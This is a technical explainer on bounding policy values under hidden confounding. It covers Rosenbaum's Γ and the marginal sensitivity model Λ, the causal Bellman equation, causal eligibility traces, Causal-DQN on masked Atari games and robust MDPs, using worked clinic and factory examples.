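1/Λ ≤ [ π_b(a | s, u) / (1 − π_b(a | s, u)) ] ÷ [ π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s)) ] ≤ Λ

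The sensitivity parameter Λ is at least 1. At Λ = 1 the hidden variable does not affect the action, so there is no confounding. In the clinic, the odds of treatment are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for mild patients, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for severe ones, and 0.5/0.5 = 1 overall. Knowing the severity therefore changes the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction, so the clinic's true Λ is 4.

*Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) describes an older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, in which the parameter Γ is the largest ratio between the odds of treatment for any two patients with the same recorded features. In the clinic, Γ is 4/0.25 = 16.

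Rosenbaum's model suits studies that match each treated patient with a similar untreated one. In the setup of *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026), the probability that a given member of the pair was the treated one is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1, the two patients are equally likely to have been the treated one. At Γ = 16, the limit is 16/17, or about 94%. If a pair in the clinic has one mild and one severe patient and only one of them was treated, the probability that it was the mild one is exactly 16/17.

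*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) compares Γ to the diameter of a set and Λ to its radius around a reference point. The overall odds always lie between the lowest and the highest odds, so Λ cannot exceed Γ. The lowest and highest odds each differ from the overall odds by a factor of at most Λ, so Γ cannot exceed Λ². The clinic is the extreme case in which Γ equals Λ². At the other extreme, if clinicians treat 99% of patients with probability 0.5 and the other 1% with probability 0.8, the overall odds are almost the same as those of the larger group, and Λ is 3.95 while Γ is 4. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) proves the general relationship. A reader who sees that a conclusion holds "up to 4" therefore needs to know which parameter is meant. The symbol alone does not identify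 it, because Hess and colleagues write Γ for what other papers call Λ.

Each model has an advantage. Rosenbaum's model does not refer to how common each hidden value is, and *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* shows that Rosenbaum's model is compatible with any observed data. The marginal model starts from π_b(a | s), which the analyst can estimate from the data. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, therefore consider the marginal model the natural choice for methods that reweight records, and most work on confounded policy learning uses it.

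### From odds to weights

To turn Λ into a bound on a policy's value, one can start from the sum for seeing, which uses the weights P(u | s, a), and the sum for doing, which uses P(u | s). By Bayes' rule,

P(u | s, a) = π_b(a | s, u) · P(u | s) / π_b(a | s)

The ratio of the doing weight to the seeing weight is therefore

W = P(u | s) / P(u | s, a) = π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u)

Multiplying each recorded reward by W corrects the confounding exactly: E[Y | s, do(a)] = E[W · Y | s, a]. In the clinic, a treated mild patient has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a treated severe patient has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Severe patients get the larger weight because the clinicians treated few of them. Of the treated patients, 80% are mild and 20% are severe, so the corrected recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the true rate.

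The analyst cannot compute W, because the file does not contain u, but knows two things about it. First, its average among the records with action a is 1, because

Σ_u W · P(u | s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) = 1

Secondly, Λ limits its range. Writing the odds given u as O_u, W equals π_b(a | s) · (1 + 1/O_u). The overall odds are π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s)), and O_u differs from them by at most a factor of Λ. Substituting the two extremes gives α ≤ W ≤ β, where

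α = π_b(a | s) + (1 − π_b(a | s)) / Λ

β = π_b(a | s) + (1 − π_b(a | s)) · Λ

Each record's weight is the share of cases in which the decision-maker took the action, plus an uncertain multiple of the share in which they did not. If they took the action 90% of the time, the weights stay between 0.925 and 1.3 even at Λ = 4. If they took it 5% of the time, the weights range from about 0.29 to 3.85. Rare actions therefore again have the widest intervals.

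### The worst case is a small linear programme

The lowest value compatible with the data and Λ is the solution to the following problem:

minimise E[w · Y | s, a] over all weights w, subject to α ≤ w ≤ β and E[w | s, a] = 1

This is a linear programme, because the objective and constraints are linear in the weights. The solution gives the low rewards the largest weight, β, and the high rewards the smallest, α. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for their weighted estimator, so one can find the solution by sorting the records by reward and trying each possible cutoff between the two weights. After sorting, this takes time proportional to the number of records.

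Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give the answer as a formula, which they also apply to sequences of decisions:

lowest value = α · (average reward) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of rewards)

The fraction 1/(1 + Λ) follows from requiring the weights to average 1. If a share q of the records has weight β and the rest have weight α, then qβ + (1 − q)α = 1. Solving for q gives 1/(1 + Λ) for any value of π_b.

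For treatment at Λ = 2, α is 0.75, and the formula uses the average outcome among the worst third of the treated patients. Since 32% of the treated patients did not recover, almost everyone in the worst third did not recover, and the average is 0.04. The lower bound is 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.52. At Λ = 4, α is 0.625 and no one in the worst fifth recovered, so the lower bound is 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.425. The upper bounds use the best outcomes in the same way.

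| Limit on the confounder | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 (no confounding) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.315 to 0.565 |
| Λ = 4 (the true value) | 0.425 to 0.80 | 0.263 to 0.638 |
| No limit | 0.34 to 0.84 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| True recovery rate | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last interval for each action is the one without assumptions. As Λ grows, α approaches π_b, and the formula turns into Manski's.

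At Λ = 2, neither interval contains the true value for its action, because the assumption behind the bounds is wrong by a factor of 2. The intervals overlap, so an analyst who used them would not claim to know which action is better. The overlap begins at about Λ = 1.81. At any smaller value, the whole interval for treatment lies above the one for no treatment, and the analyst would confidently recommend treatment, which is the worse action. Treatment also has the higher lower bound at every Λ, so comparing the worst cases does not settle which action to choose.

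At Λ = 4, the lower bound of 0.425 is sharp, but the true rate is 0.5. The gap arises because the worst case assumes a hidden variable that predicts recovery as well as Λ allows, while severity predicts it only roughly. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) shows that Λ can also be read as a limit on how much outcomes differ between the treated and untreated groups. If the clinic had treated everybody, 32% of the patients it actually treated and 68% of the others would have stayed ill. The ratio of these rates is about 2.13, and the interval for treatment includes the truth when Λ is at least 2.13. For no treatment, the corresponding figure is 2.64.

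Without the requirement that the weights average 1, the lower bound for treatment at Λ = 2 would be 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51 instead of 0.52, which is still valid but not sharp. The difference is small here, but it can be larger in a file with many different states when a method requires the weights to average 1 only across the whole file, because some states then receive too much weight.

Sharpness is harder to achieve with more than two actions. Hess and colleagues compute a sharp bound for each action, average the bounds according to how often the policy takes each action, and state that the result is sharp for any number of actions. But Bruns-Smith and Zhou give a counterexample in which the worst cases for three or more actions cannot all occur together, because the action probabilities must add up to 1. The average is still a valid bound, but it may be too low for a policy that randomises.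 This problem does not arise for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

### Adding sampling error back in

All these figures assume unlimited data. With a real sample, the ends of the interval are estimates. Zhao and colleagues account for this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original records with replacement. For each new sample, they compute the lowest and highest estimates that Λ allows. A 95% confidence interval then runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest estimates to the 97.5th percentile of the highest. With enough data, it covers the whole identified set with a probability of at least 95%. As the sample grows, this interval shrinks towards the limits that Λ implies.

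A larger Λ also makes the bounds harder to estimate, as Bruns-Smith and Zhou note, because the formula relies on a smaller tail of the data. With 1,000 treated patients, the worst third contains 333 of them. At Λ = 15, the worst sixteenth contains about 62.

### How analysts choose Λ

One way to choose Λ is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. For each recorded variable, Bruns-Smith and Zhou predict the action with and without it and calculate how much the odds change. The analyst sets Λ to the largest change or to a percentile of the changes. In their example, a patient's smoking status is the strongest recorded influence on treatment and changes the odds by a factor of 3. A practitioner who does not believe that any hidden variable matters more than smoking can choose Λ = 3.

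The comparison is easy to explain but can go wrong in several ways. If two recorded variables are nearly duplicates, leaving out either one hardly changes the predicted odds, so the method understates how much they matter. The largest change can depend on a single unusual patient, while using a percentile leaves out the patients for whom the choice was most predictable. Most importantly, the strongest reason for a decision may be one that nobody recorded. Suppose the analyst estimates a largest factor of 1.5 from a similar clinic's records and uses it for the hidden-severity clinic. The intervals are then 0.60 to 0.73 for treatment and 0.35 to 0.52 for no treatment, which would lead the analyst to choose the wrong action.

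A second method is to ask people who know how the decisions were made, for instance whether an impression of frailty could have doubled the odds of treatment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou consider a limit on people's choices more credible than a direct limit on the errors in the outcome probabilities. The question is still difficult because Λ has to hold for every patient, not just on average. If clinicians never treat patients with some unrecorded allergy, those patients' odds of treatment are zero and no finite Λ is correct, even if there are very few such patients.

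A third approach is to report the value at which the conclusion fails instead of choosing one. *Re-Evaluating Strengthened-IV Designs* (2019) describes the usual practice with Rosenbaum's Γ, which is to raise it gradually, recompute the worst-case p-value each time and report where the result stops being statistically significant. For the clinic, an analyst would report that treatment looks better as long as Λ is below 1.81. Readers can then judge whether a hidden variable could be that strong. Bruns-Smith and Zhou consider a policy very robust if it beats current practice until Λ = 10, because only an enormous hidden influence could overturn the result.

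This approach had its best-known success in the debate over smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later, in what Zhao and colleagues call the first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study. They calculated that if smoking had no effect, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought a genetic trait could be so closely tied to smoking, and the calculation strengthened the case that smoking was harmful.

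The argument worked because the threshold was so high. A threshold of 1.81 would not have convinced anyone who already suspected a hidden cause. Zhao and colleagues also discuss beta carotene, an antioxidant. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the data strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene than among those who did not. The results most probably disagree because of confounding, since people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

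One objection to the marginal sensitivity model is that it places no limit on how the hidden variable affects the outcome, so the worst case may require an implausible pattern, such as weights that jump from α to β at a precise level of reward. Zhao and colleagues show how to rule out such jumps by requiring the weights to change smoothly, though the fast sorting method then no longer works. They defend making no further assumptions because, they argue, nobody can check a detailed model of an unobserved variable. Other methods that specify the exact form of the confounding give simpler estimates, but an analyst can try only a few forms and has to hope that others would lead to similar results.

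More generally, people may choose an assumption because it gives the answer they want. Manski observes that the scientific community rewards strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple recommendations, which tempts researchers to make stronger assumptions than they can defend. An analyst who wants a clear recommendation is similarly tempted to choose a small Λ. Manski advises starting with what the data show without assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much each contributes. In the clinic, that means publishing the whole table, including the last interval, rather than only the row for a preferred Λ.

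### Why the records cannot test Λ

Every recorded file is compatible with Λ = 1, as the coin-toss clinic illustrates. Manski makes this point about missing outcomes in general, since one can always suppose that the unseen cases would have had the same rewards as the seen ones. Comparing Λ with recorded variables does not solve this problem, because it measures the strength of those variables and requires assuming that the hidden one is similar.

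Data from outside the file can help rule out values of Λ. If the hidden-severity clinic ran a large randomised trial, it would find recovery rates of 0.5 with treatment and 0.6 without. The clinic could then rule out every Λ below 2.64, because at least one of the two intervals would exclude the recovery rate found in the trial. It could not tell that the clinicians' actual Λ was 4, since every value above 2.64 also fits the trial results. After the trial, the clinic would no longer need the bounds for these two policies, but it would have learned how far to trust a small Λ in records of other decisions by the same clinicians.

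## Many decisions, with no limit on the confounder

Manski's bounds for a single decision extend to each step of a sequence of decisions, where they limit the average reward and the probability of each next state. *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, a 2024 technical report by Zhang and Bareinboim, builds these bounds into the Bellman equation. The result, which they call the causal Bellman equation, gives the lowest or highest value a policy could have in any world that fits the data.

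### The causal Bellman equation

The equation applies to a confounded Markov decision process with a memoryless confounder, which the environment draws afresh at each step. Rewards lie between L and H. Of all the times the process was in state s, the demonstrator (whoever made the recorded decisions) took action a in a share π_b(a | s). The data show the rewards and next states for this share. For the rest, the average reward of action a could be as low as L, and the next state could be anything. The true probability that action a leads from s to s′ therefore lies between

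π_b(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)   and   π_b(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) + 1 − π_b(a | s)

In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a player walks towards a goal on a board of nine squares in changing wind. The air is calm 60% of the time, and the wind blows in each of four directions 10% of the time. A player who steps down from the top-left corner while the wind blows south moves two squares, to the bottom-left corner. The demonstrator can feel the wind, and from the top-left corner steps right when it blows north or south and down otherwise. In the data, a step down from that corner therefore never ends in the bottom-left corner, but for a player who cannot feel the wind it would do so 10% of the time. The demonstrator steps down 80% of the time, so the bounds on this probability are 0 and 0.2.

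In the worst case, all of the unknown probability goes to the state with the lowest value. Writing Q⁻ and V⁻ for the lower bounds on the values of actions and states, this gives

Q⁻(s, a) = π_b(a | s) · ( E[Y | s, a] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V⁻(s′) ) + (1 − π_b(a | s)) · ( L + γ min_s′ V⁻(s′) )

The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman equation, and the second is the worst reward followed by the worst next state. For a fixed policy π, V⁻(s) is the average of Q⁻(s, a) over the actions that π would take. Li and colleagues instead set V⁻(s) to the largest Q⁻(s, a), which gives the policy with the best worst case. Replacing L with H and the minimum with a maximum gives upper bounds. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses such an upper bound to guide a learner that can still try actions in the environment, and so can discover when an estimate is too high.

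Both brackets need the discount factor γ, because without it the values could grow without limit. Li and colleagues include γ in their main statement of the equation and in their algorithm, but omit it when they rewrite the equation as a single average and in their slides presenting the paper. With γ below 1, the calculation converges from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most c, applying the equation once brings them to within γc of each other, because the weights on the next states add up to 1.

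Zhang and Bareinboim state that the bounds are sharp. When nothing limits the confounder, every action's worst outcome can occur in the same world, since each concerns cases in which the demonstrator took a different action. But the worst case also includes moves that may be physically impossible, such as a jump from one corner of the board to the opposite one. An analyst who knows which moves are possible can take the minimum over only the states reachable by those moves to get a higher bound that is still valid.

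### What the bound guarantees

Let π⁻ be the policy that picks the action with the highest Q⁻ in each state. Li and colleagues justify deploying it with two inequalities:

value of the best policy in the real world ≥ value of π⁻ in the real world ≥ value of π⁻ in the worst world

The right-hand inequality is the guarantee. The real world is one of the worlds that fit the data, so π⁻ earns at least as much there as in the worst of them. The learner has already computed that worst-case value, which is therefore a lower bound on what the deployed policy earns on average, however strong the hidden confounder is. The guarantee requires enough data to estimate the recorded frequencies, a true lower bound L on rewards, and a confounder that the environment draws afresh at each step.

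The bound can never exceed the demonstrator's value. In any state, that value is an average over all the recorded actions. The bound for action a keeps that action's share of the average and replaces the rest with the worst reward and the worst next state. In the clinic with hidden severity, the bound for treating everybody is 0.34, while the clinicians achieved 0.55. The bound therefore gives no reason to switch to the learned policy if the demonstrator can stay in charge. It is more useful when a program has to take over and somebody needs to know how badly it could do.

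### How quickly the bound falls

Suppose there is only one state, the demonstrator chooses equally often among K actions, and every recorded reward is 1. The floor is 0 and γ is 0.9. The nominal value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. For the lower bound, the equation becomes

V⁻ = (1/K) · (1 + 0.9 V⁻) + (1 − 1/K) · (0 + 0.9 V⁻) = 1/K + 0.9 V⁻

so V⁻ = 10/K. With ten actions the bound is 1, a tenth of the nominal value, although no recorded reward was ever below 1.

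Here the worst next state doesn't lower the bound, because there is only one state. A second example adds a dead end, a state where every reward is 0 and no action leads back. Some recorded episodes started in the dead end, but no recorded action led there from the original state. In the worst case, the unknown share of each step now goes to the dead end, and the equation becomes V⁻ = (1/K) · (1 + 0.9 V⁻). The table gives both bounds for an action that the demonstrator took in a share p of cases, where p = 1/K if all actions are equally common.

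| Share of cases in which the demonstrator took the action | Bound with one state | Bound with a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.74 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 |

With a dead end, the share p multiplies the discount factor. If p is 50%, a reward one step ahead counts 0.45 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten steps ahead hardly counts. So the bound is close to the nominal value only if the demonstrator almost always did what the policy would do.

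### Why the bound favours imitation

A single decision with two actions shows how this affects the choice of policy. The demonstrator took the common action 90% of the time, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rare action 10% of the time, with an average reward of 1.0. The lowest possible reward is 0, so the lower bounds are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the common action and 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 for the rare one. A learner that maximises the lower bound picks the common action. If the demonstrator had been choosing at random, the rare action would be better by 0.4, but the learner would still pick the common one, however many records it had.

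The general pattern is easier to see if w stands for the worst case, L + γ min V⁻, and q(s, a) for the first bracket of the equation. Then

Q⁻(s, a) = w + π_b(a | s) · ( q(s, a) − w )

Since w is the same for every action, the learner ranks actions by how often the demonstrator took them, multiplied by how much better than the worst case they appear to be. In the example, the learner would choose the rare action only if its average reward were above 5.4. If the demonstrator always took the same action in a given state, every other action has the value w and the learner copies the demonstrator.

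If the demonstrator took every action equally often, the learner ranks them by q, much as it would if it ignored confounding. In the hidden-severity clinic, where clinicians treated half of the patients, the learner therefore recommends treatment, the worse option. The guarantee still holds, because treating everybody achieves 0.5, but the causal bound has corrected the estimate of how good the policy is without correcting the choice of policy.

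Conservative Q-learning also steers a policy towards recorded actions, but needs to do so less strongly as the dataset grows. The causal Bellman equation keeps steering the policy towards those actions however large the dataset becomes.

### Learning the bounds one record at a time

To solve the equation directly, an analyst has to estimate the frequency of every action and transition. Zhang and Bareinboim also give algorithms that work through the records one at a time. They rely on a second way of writing the bound for a policy π:

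V⁻(s) = Σ_a π_b(a | s) · [ π(a | s) · ( E[Y | s, a] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V⁻(s′) ) + (1 − π(a | s)) · ( L + γ min_s′ V⁻(s′) ) ]

Both forms give the same value because they apply the worst case whenever actions drawn independently from the target policy and the behaviour policy π_b would differ. In this form, π_b is only the frequency of each action in the data, so an algorithm that uses every record weights the actions by these frequencies automatically.

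For each record, the algorithm computes the difference between a new estimate and the old one:

δ = π(A_t | S_t) · ( Y_t + γ V(S_{t+1}) ) + (1 − π(A_t | S_t)) · ( L + γ min V ) − V(S_t)

The algorithm then moves its estimate for the current state slightly in the direction of δ. It also updates its estimates for earlier states, using a number for each state called an eligibility trace. The trace rises by 1 when the player visits the state. At every step, the algorithm multiplies the trace by γ, by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, and by the target policy's probability of the action just taken. A surprising reward therefore changes the values of the states that led to it, but only along paths that the target policy might have followed.

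Standard methods of this type multiply by π / π_b instead. Hidden confounding makes that ratio misleading, because the analyst cannot tell from the file how the behaviour policy depended on the hidden variable. The ratio also fails when the target policy would take an action that the behaviour policy never took, because π_b is then zero. The causal version never divides by π_b. If a target policy always goes left in a state where the demonstrator always went right, every record from that state contributes L + γ min V. The resulting bound is valid, but it gives the analyst no new information about going left.

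Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the estimates converge to the bounds if the algorithm applies its updates at the end of each episode. They tested it on the windy board with 50,000 samples. When the demonstrator could feel the wind, three standard methods gave wrong values for the target policy, while the causal bounds contained the true values. The same happened with a demonstrator who ignored the wind but always walked to the centre first, so some of the target policy's moves never appeared in the data. Valid bounds have to contain the truth, so these tests mainly confirm that the algorithms work as intended. A board of nine squares is too small to show how wide the bounds would be in a realistic problem. The published version, *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), describes the work as the first extension of this family of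 algorithms to data with hidden confounding and missing actions.

### Causal-DQN and the masked video games

Li and colleagues combined the equation for the best worst-case policy with the deep Q-network (DQN). An ordinary DQN uses each record to update only the value of the recorded action, whereas Causal-DQN updates the value of every action. The training target for the recorded action is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The target for every other action is L plus the discounted value of the worst state. The average of these targets over many records reproduces the causal Bellman equation without a separate estimate of π_b.

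The algorithm cannot check every possible screen to find the worst state, so it samples some at random and takes the lowest value. The sample will usually miss the true minimum, which makes the bound too high, while errors in the network may make it too low. The formal guarantee therefore does not hold for the trained network.

The masked game of Pong, in which the learner cannot see the opponent, is one of twelve Atari games in the experiment. In each game, the demonstrator was a trained program that saw the full colour screen, while the learners saw grey images with part of the screen masked. Li and colleagues compared Causal-DQN with an ordinary DQN trained on the demonstrator's masked play, a version of that DQN with memory, and a DQN that learned by playing the masked game itself. Training lasted 1 million steps, and they averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.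 The table gives average scores for six of the games.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Random play | DQN on demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Score, lives | 1.7 | 1.2 | 131.2 | 219.2 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 68.4 | 281.6 | 980.0 | 1,412.4 |
| Pong | Score, opponent | −20.7 | −20.8 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Boxing | Score, time, right half of the ring | 0.1 | −9.8 | 71.5 | 89.0 |
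| Gopher | Score, the gopher's tunnel | 257.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 | 5,480.6 |
| ChopperCommand | Score, lives, radar map | 811.0 | 1,076.0 | 1,658.0 | 1,280.0 |

Across the twelve games, Causal-DQN's mean return was 1.04 times the demonstrator's, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 times for the three DQN baselines. It beat the demonstrator in seven games, though only barely in Pong and Qbert. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have learned to rely on irrelevant parts of the screen, which the mask removes.

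The learned policies also differed from the demonstrator's. In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a tunnelling animal, and the demonstrator tracks the animal while it is underground. Causal-DQN, which cannot see the tunnel, waits near the centre and moves when the gopher starts digging out. In Boxing, the demonstrator trades blows in the middle of the ring, while Causal-DQN defends the left side.

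### What else could explain the scores

The gap between Causal-DQN and the baselines is too large to be noise. It is less clear whether the gap comes from correcting for hidden confounding, because the baselines might have failed anyway and imitation alone might have succeeded.

One million steps is a short training run for a DQN. Li and colleagues report that the DQN playing the masked game itself usually starts to improve after about 3 million steps, so it had barely begun to learn when the experiment ended.

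Learning from another player's experience is also hard for a DQN when there is no hidden confounder. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on the same data in the same order. The active network played the game and produced the data, and the passive network only trained on it. Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Even a passive network that started as an exact copy of a good player soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

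Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the network's value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. Causal-DQN gives those actions a low target in every record, which would address the problem with or without confounding. Pong was an exception in some of Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, so passive learning alone may not explain the baselines' failure in masked Pong, although training in those experiments lasted 200 times as long.

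The masks give a further reason for doubt. In six of the twelve games, including Breakout and Seaquest, they hid only the score and the remaining lives, which Li and colleagues chose because human players make little use of them. The number of lives left in Breakout is probably a weak confounder because it hardly changes where the ball goes next, though it may indicate how far the game has progressed. Yet the DQN trained on the demonstrator's play scored below random play in Breakout, which is hard to attribute to such weak confounding. Li and colleagues don't report training the same DQN on the demonstrator's play with the full screen visible, a test that would show how much of the failure the mask caused.

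Imitation could explain much of Causal-DQN's success. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) trained networks with an extra penalty that forces the value of every other action below that of the demonstrator's action. According to the paper, this makes the resulting policy imitate the demonstrator. The low targets in Causal-DQN also push the policy towards imitation. The obvious comparison is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the masked screen and ignores rewards. The main results and appendices for Causal-DQN include neither this comparison nor one with conservative Q-learning or any similar offline method.

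The unfamiliar playing styles are some evidence against imitation, but not conclusive. A network that cannot see the gopher has to choose the same action wherever the gopher is, so even a perfect imitator would play differently from the demonstrator. An imitator could also beat a demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes, by always choosing the demonstrator's most common action.

A second set of experiments used a stronger demonstrator. Causal-DQN's scores rose in seven games, but its mean return relative to the demonstrator fell to 0.55, and it beat the demonstrator only in Gopher. The original demonstrator had been weak in ChopperCommand, scoring 1,280 compared with the new one's 21,682. In Boxing, the new demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered, and Causal-DQN scored −16.9, worse than random play. When Li and colleagues masked the other half instead, Causal-DQN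 reached the maximum score of 100.

Asterix was another failure, with 586 points against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues suspect that this demonstrator switched between several equally good actions, which a policy that always picks the same action cannot reproduce. Another possible reason, based on the equation, is that dividing the demonstrator's choices among K actions also divides the bound, as in the example with one state.

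The experiments also differ from the setting of the theory. Causal-DQN gets a new move from the demonstrator at every training step instead of learning from a fixed record. The full version sometimes replaces that move with a random one, so part of the data comes from an experiment rather than observation. The equation also assumes a fresh confounder at each step, but the masked objects persist from one frame to the next. For example, an opponent's paddle in Pong is usually close to where it was a moment earlier.

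In their conclusion, Li and colleagues extend the argument to language models trained on human feedback, where people's preferences depend on emotions, social norms and other things the data do not record. They also write that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance". Both concerns are plausible, but the paper has no experiments with language models or human feedback and does not vary network or dataset size.

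### A later test on fixed data

*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, fills some of these gaps. It uses fixed datasets for 25 tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves objects. The demonstrators knew the exact positions of the objects, while the learners saw only small, partly obstructed images. Causal flow Q-learning succeeded in about 35% of attempts on average. Among the baselines, flow Q-learning, the method it modifies, succeeded in about 29%, and ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, in about 27%.

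This is better evidence that the approach can compete with standard offline learning, but it does not test the causal Bellman equation. The new method instead trains several Q-networks on the confounded data with the ordinary Bellman equation. Another network estimates whether an action resembles the demonstrator's. If it does, the method averages the Q-networks' values, and if not, it gives more weight to the lowest. Li and colleagues use this lowest value in place of the minimum over all states, which they considered too pessimistic. In their tests, fewer networks generally worked better, perhaps because the minimum over many networks was also too low.

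Disagreement between networks trained on the same records measures statistical uncertainty, not confounding. The improvement on the robot tasks may therefore come from better statistical pessimism or from staying closer to the demonstrator. The main results again leave out plain behaviour cloning, so it is unclear how much of the success could have come from imitation alone.

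## Many decisions, with a limit on the confounder

The causal Bellman equation gives low bounds because it assumes no limit on how strongly the hidden confounder influences the recorded actions. The sensitivity parameter Λ limits that influence, which narrows the interval for a single decision. It can also narrow the interval for a sequence of decisions if the confounder is memoryless.

### Why it helps if the confounder has no memory

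Suppose a factory has many identical machines, and each morning an operator decides whether to run each machine at full or half speed. A working machine earns 1 a day, and a broken one earns nothing from then on. The operator can see whether the day's batch of raw material is good or bad, but the log does not record the batch's quality. Half the batches are good. The operator chooses full speed for 80% of good batches and 20% of bad ones. At full speed, a machine breaks down with probability 0.05 on a good batch and 0.3 on a bad one.

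In the log, 10% of full-speed days end in a breakdown (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3). If a program ran the machines at full speed every day, the rate would be 17.5% (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3). With a discount factor of 0.9, the nominal value of this policy is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, but the true value is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.825) = 3.88.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, call a confounder memoryless if its next value does not depend on the current state, the current action or its own current value. The factory's batches satisfy this condition, because today's batch says nothing about tomorrow's. The probability of each hidden value in a given state is then the same whichever policy led there, so one can average the hidden variable out:

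P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) · P(u | s)

Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that any policy that uses only recorded information faces an ordinary Markov decision process with these transition probabilities. In the factory, its two states are working and broken. An analyst who knew the probabilities could apply the usual Bellman equation. The only remaining difficulty is that averages taken from the log give the values of u the wrong weights.

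A persistent confounder would also make the problem partially observable, and therefore much harder to solve even with the right probabilities. If one bad delivery lasted a month, for example, a run of breakdowns would be a sign of bad material, and a good policy would have to take the whole history into account.

Unlike Λ, the memoryless assumption has consequences that an analyst can check in the data. If it holds, earlier states and actions should not help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. With month-long deliveries they would help, because an operator who chose half speed yesterday probably saw bad material, so a machine running at full speed today would be more likely to break. Passing this test does not prove the assumption, because the records cover only the process under the operator's policy.

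### Transition probabilities within limits

For a single decision, the analyst corrects each recorded reward with an unknown weight, which Λ and the frequency of the action keep between α and β. With many decisions, the same weights apply to the next state:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = w(s′) · P(s′ | s, a), where α ≤ w(s′) ≤ β and the new probabilities add up to 1

This defines a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. Looking for the policy that does best under the worst probabilities in such sets is a robust Markov decision process, a problem that operations researchers had studied long before anyone applied it to confounding. Its solution satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

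Q⁻(s, a) = min over permitted w of Σ_s′ w(s′) · P(s′ | s, a) · ( Y + γ V⁻(s′) )

Here Y is the reward, which may depend on s, a and s′. V⁻(s) is the average of Q⁻(s, a) over the target policy's actions, or the largest Q⁻(s, a) if the aim is to find the best policy.

The minimum has the same closed form as for one decision. Writing G for the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, G = Y + γ V⁻(S′),

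Q⁻(s, a) = α · (average G) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of G)

The last decision has no next state, so G is just the reward. For treatment in the clinic at Λ = 2, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.52, as before.

In the factory at Λ = 2, α is again 0.75, because the operator chooses full speed half of the time. A working machine run at full speed still works the next day in 90% of cases. The worst third of cases consists of the 10% in which the machine breaks down and another 23% in which it does not, so the machine still works in 70% of that third. The lowest probability of still working is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the lower bound on the policy's value is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) = 4.26.

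| Limit on the confounder | Highest daily breakdown probability | Lowest value of "always full speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 (no confounding) | 0.10 | 5.26 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.15 | 4.26 |
| Λ = 4 (the true value) | 0.25 | 3.08 |
| Λ without limit | 0.55 | 1.68 |
| Truth | 0.175 | 3.88 |

At Λ = 2 the bound is too high, because the operator relied on the batch more than the analyst assumed. The table also shows how errors accumulate. Between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2, the daily probability of still working falls by about 6%, but the value falls by 19%.

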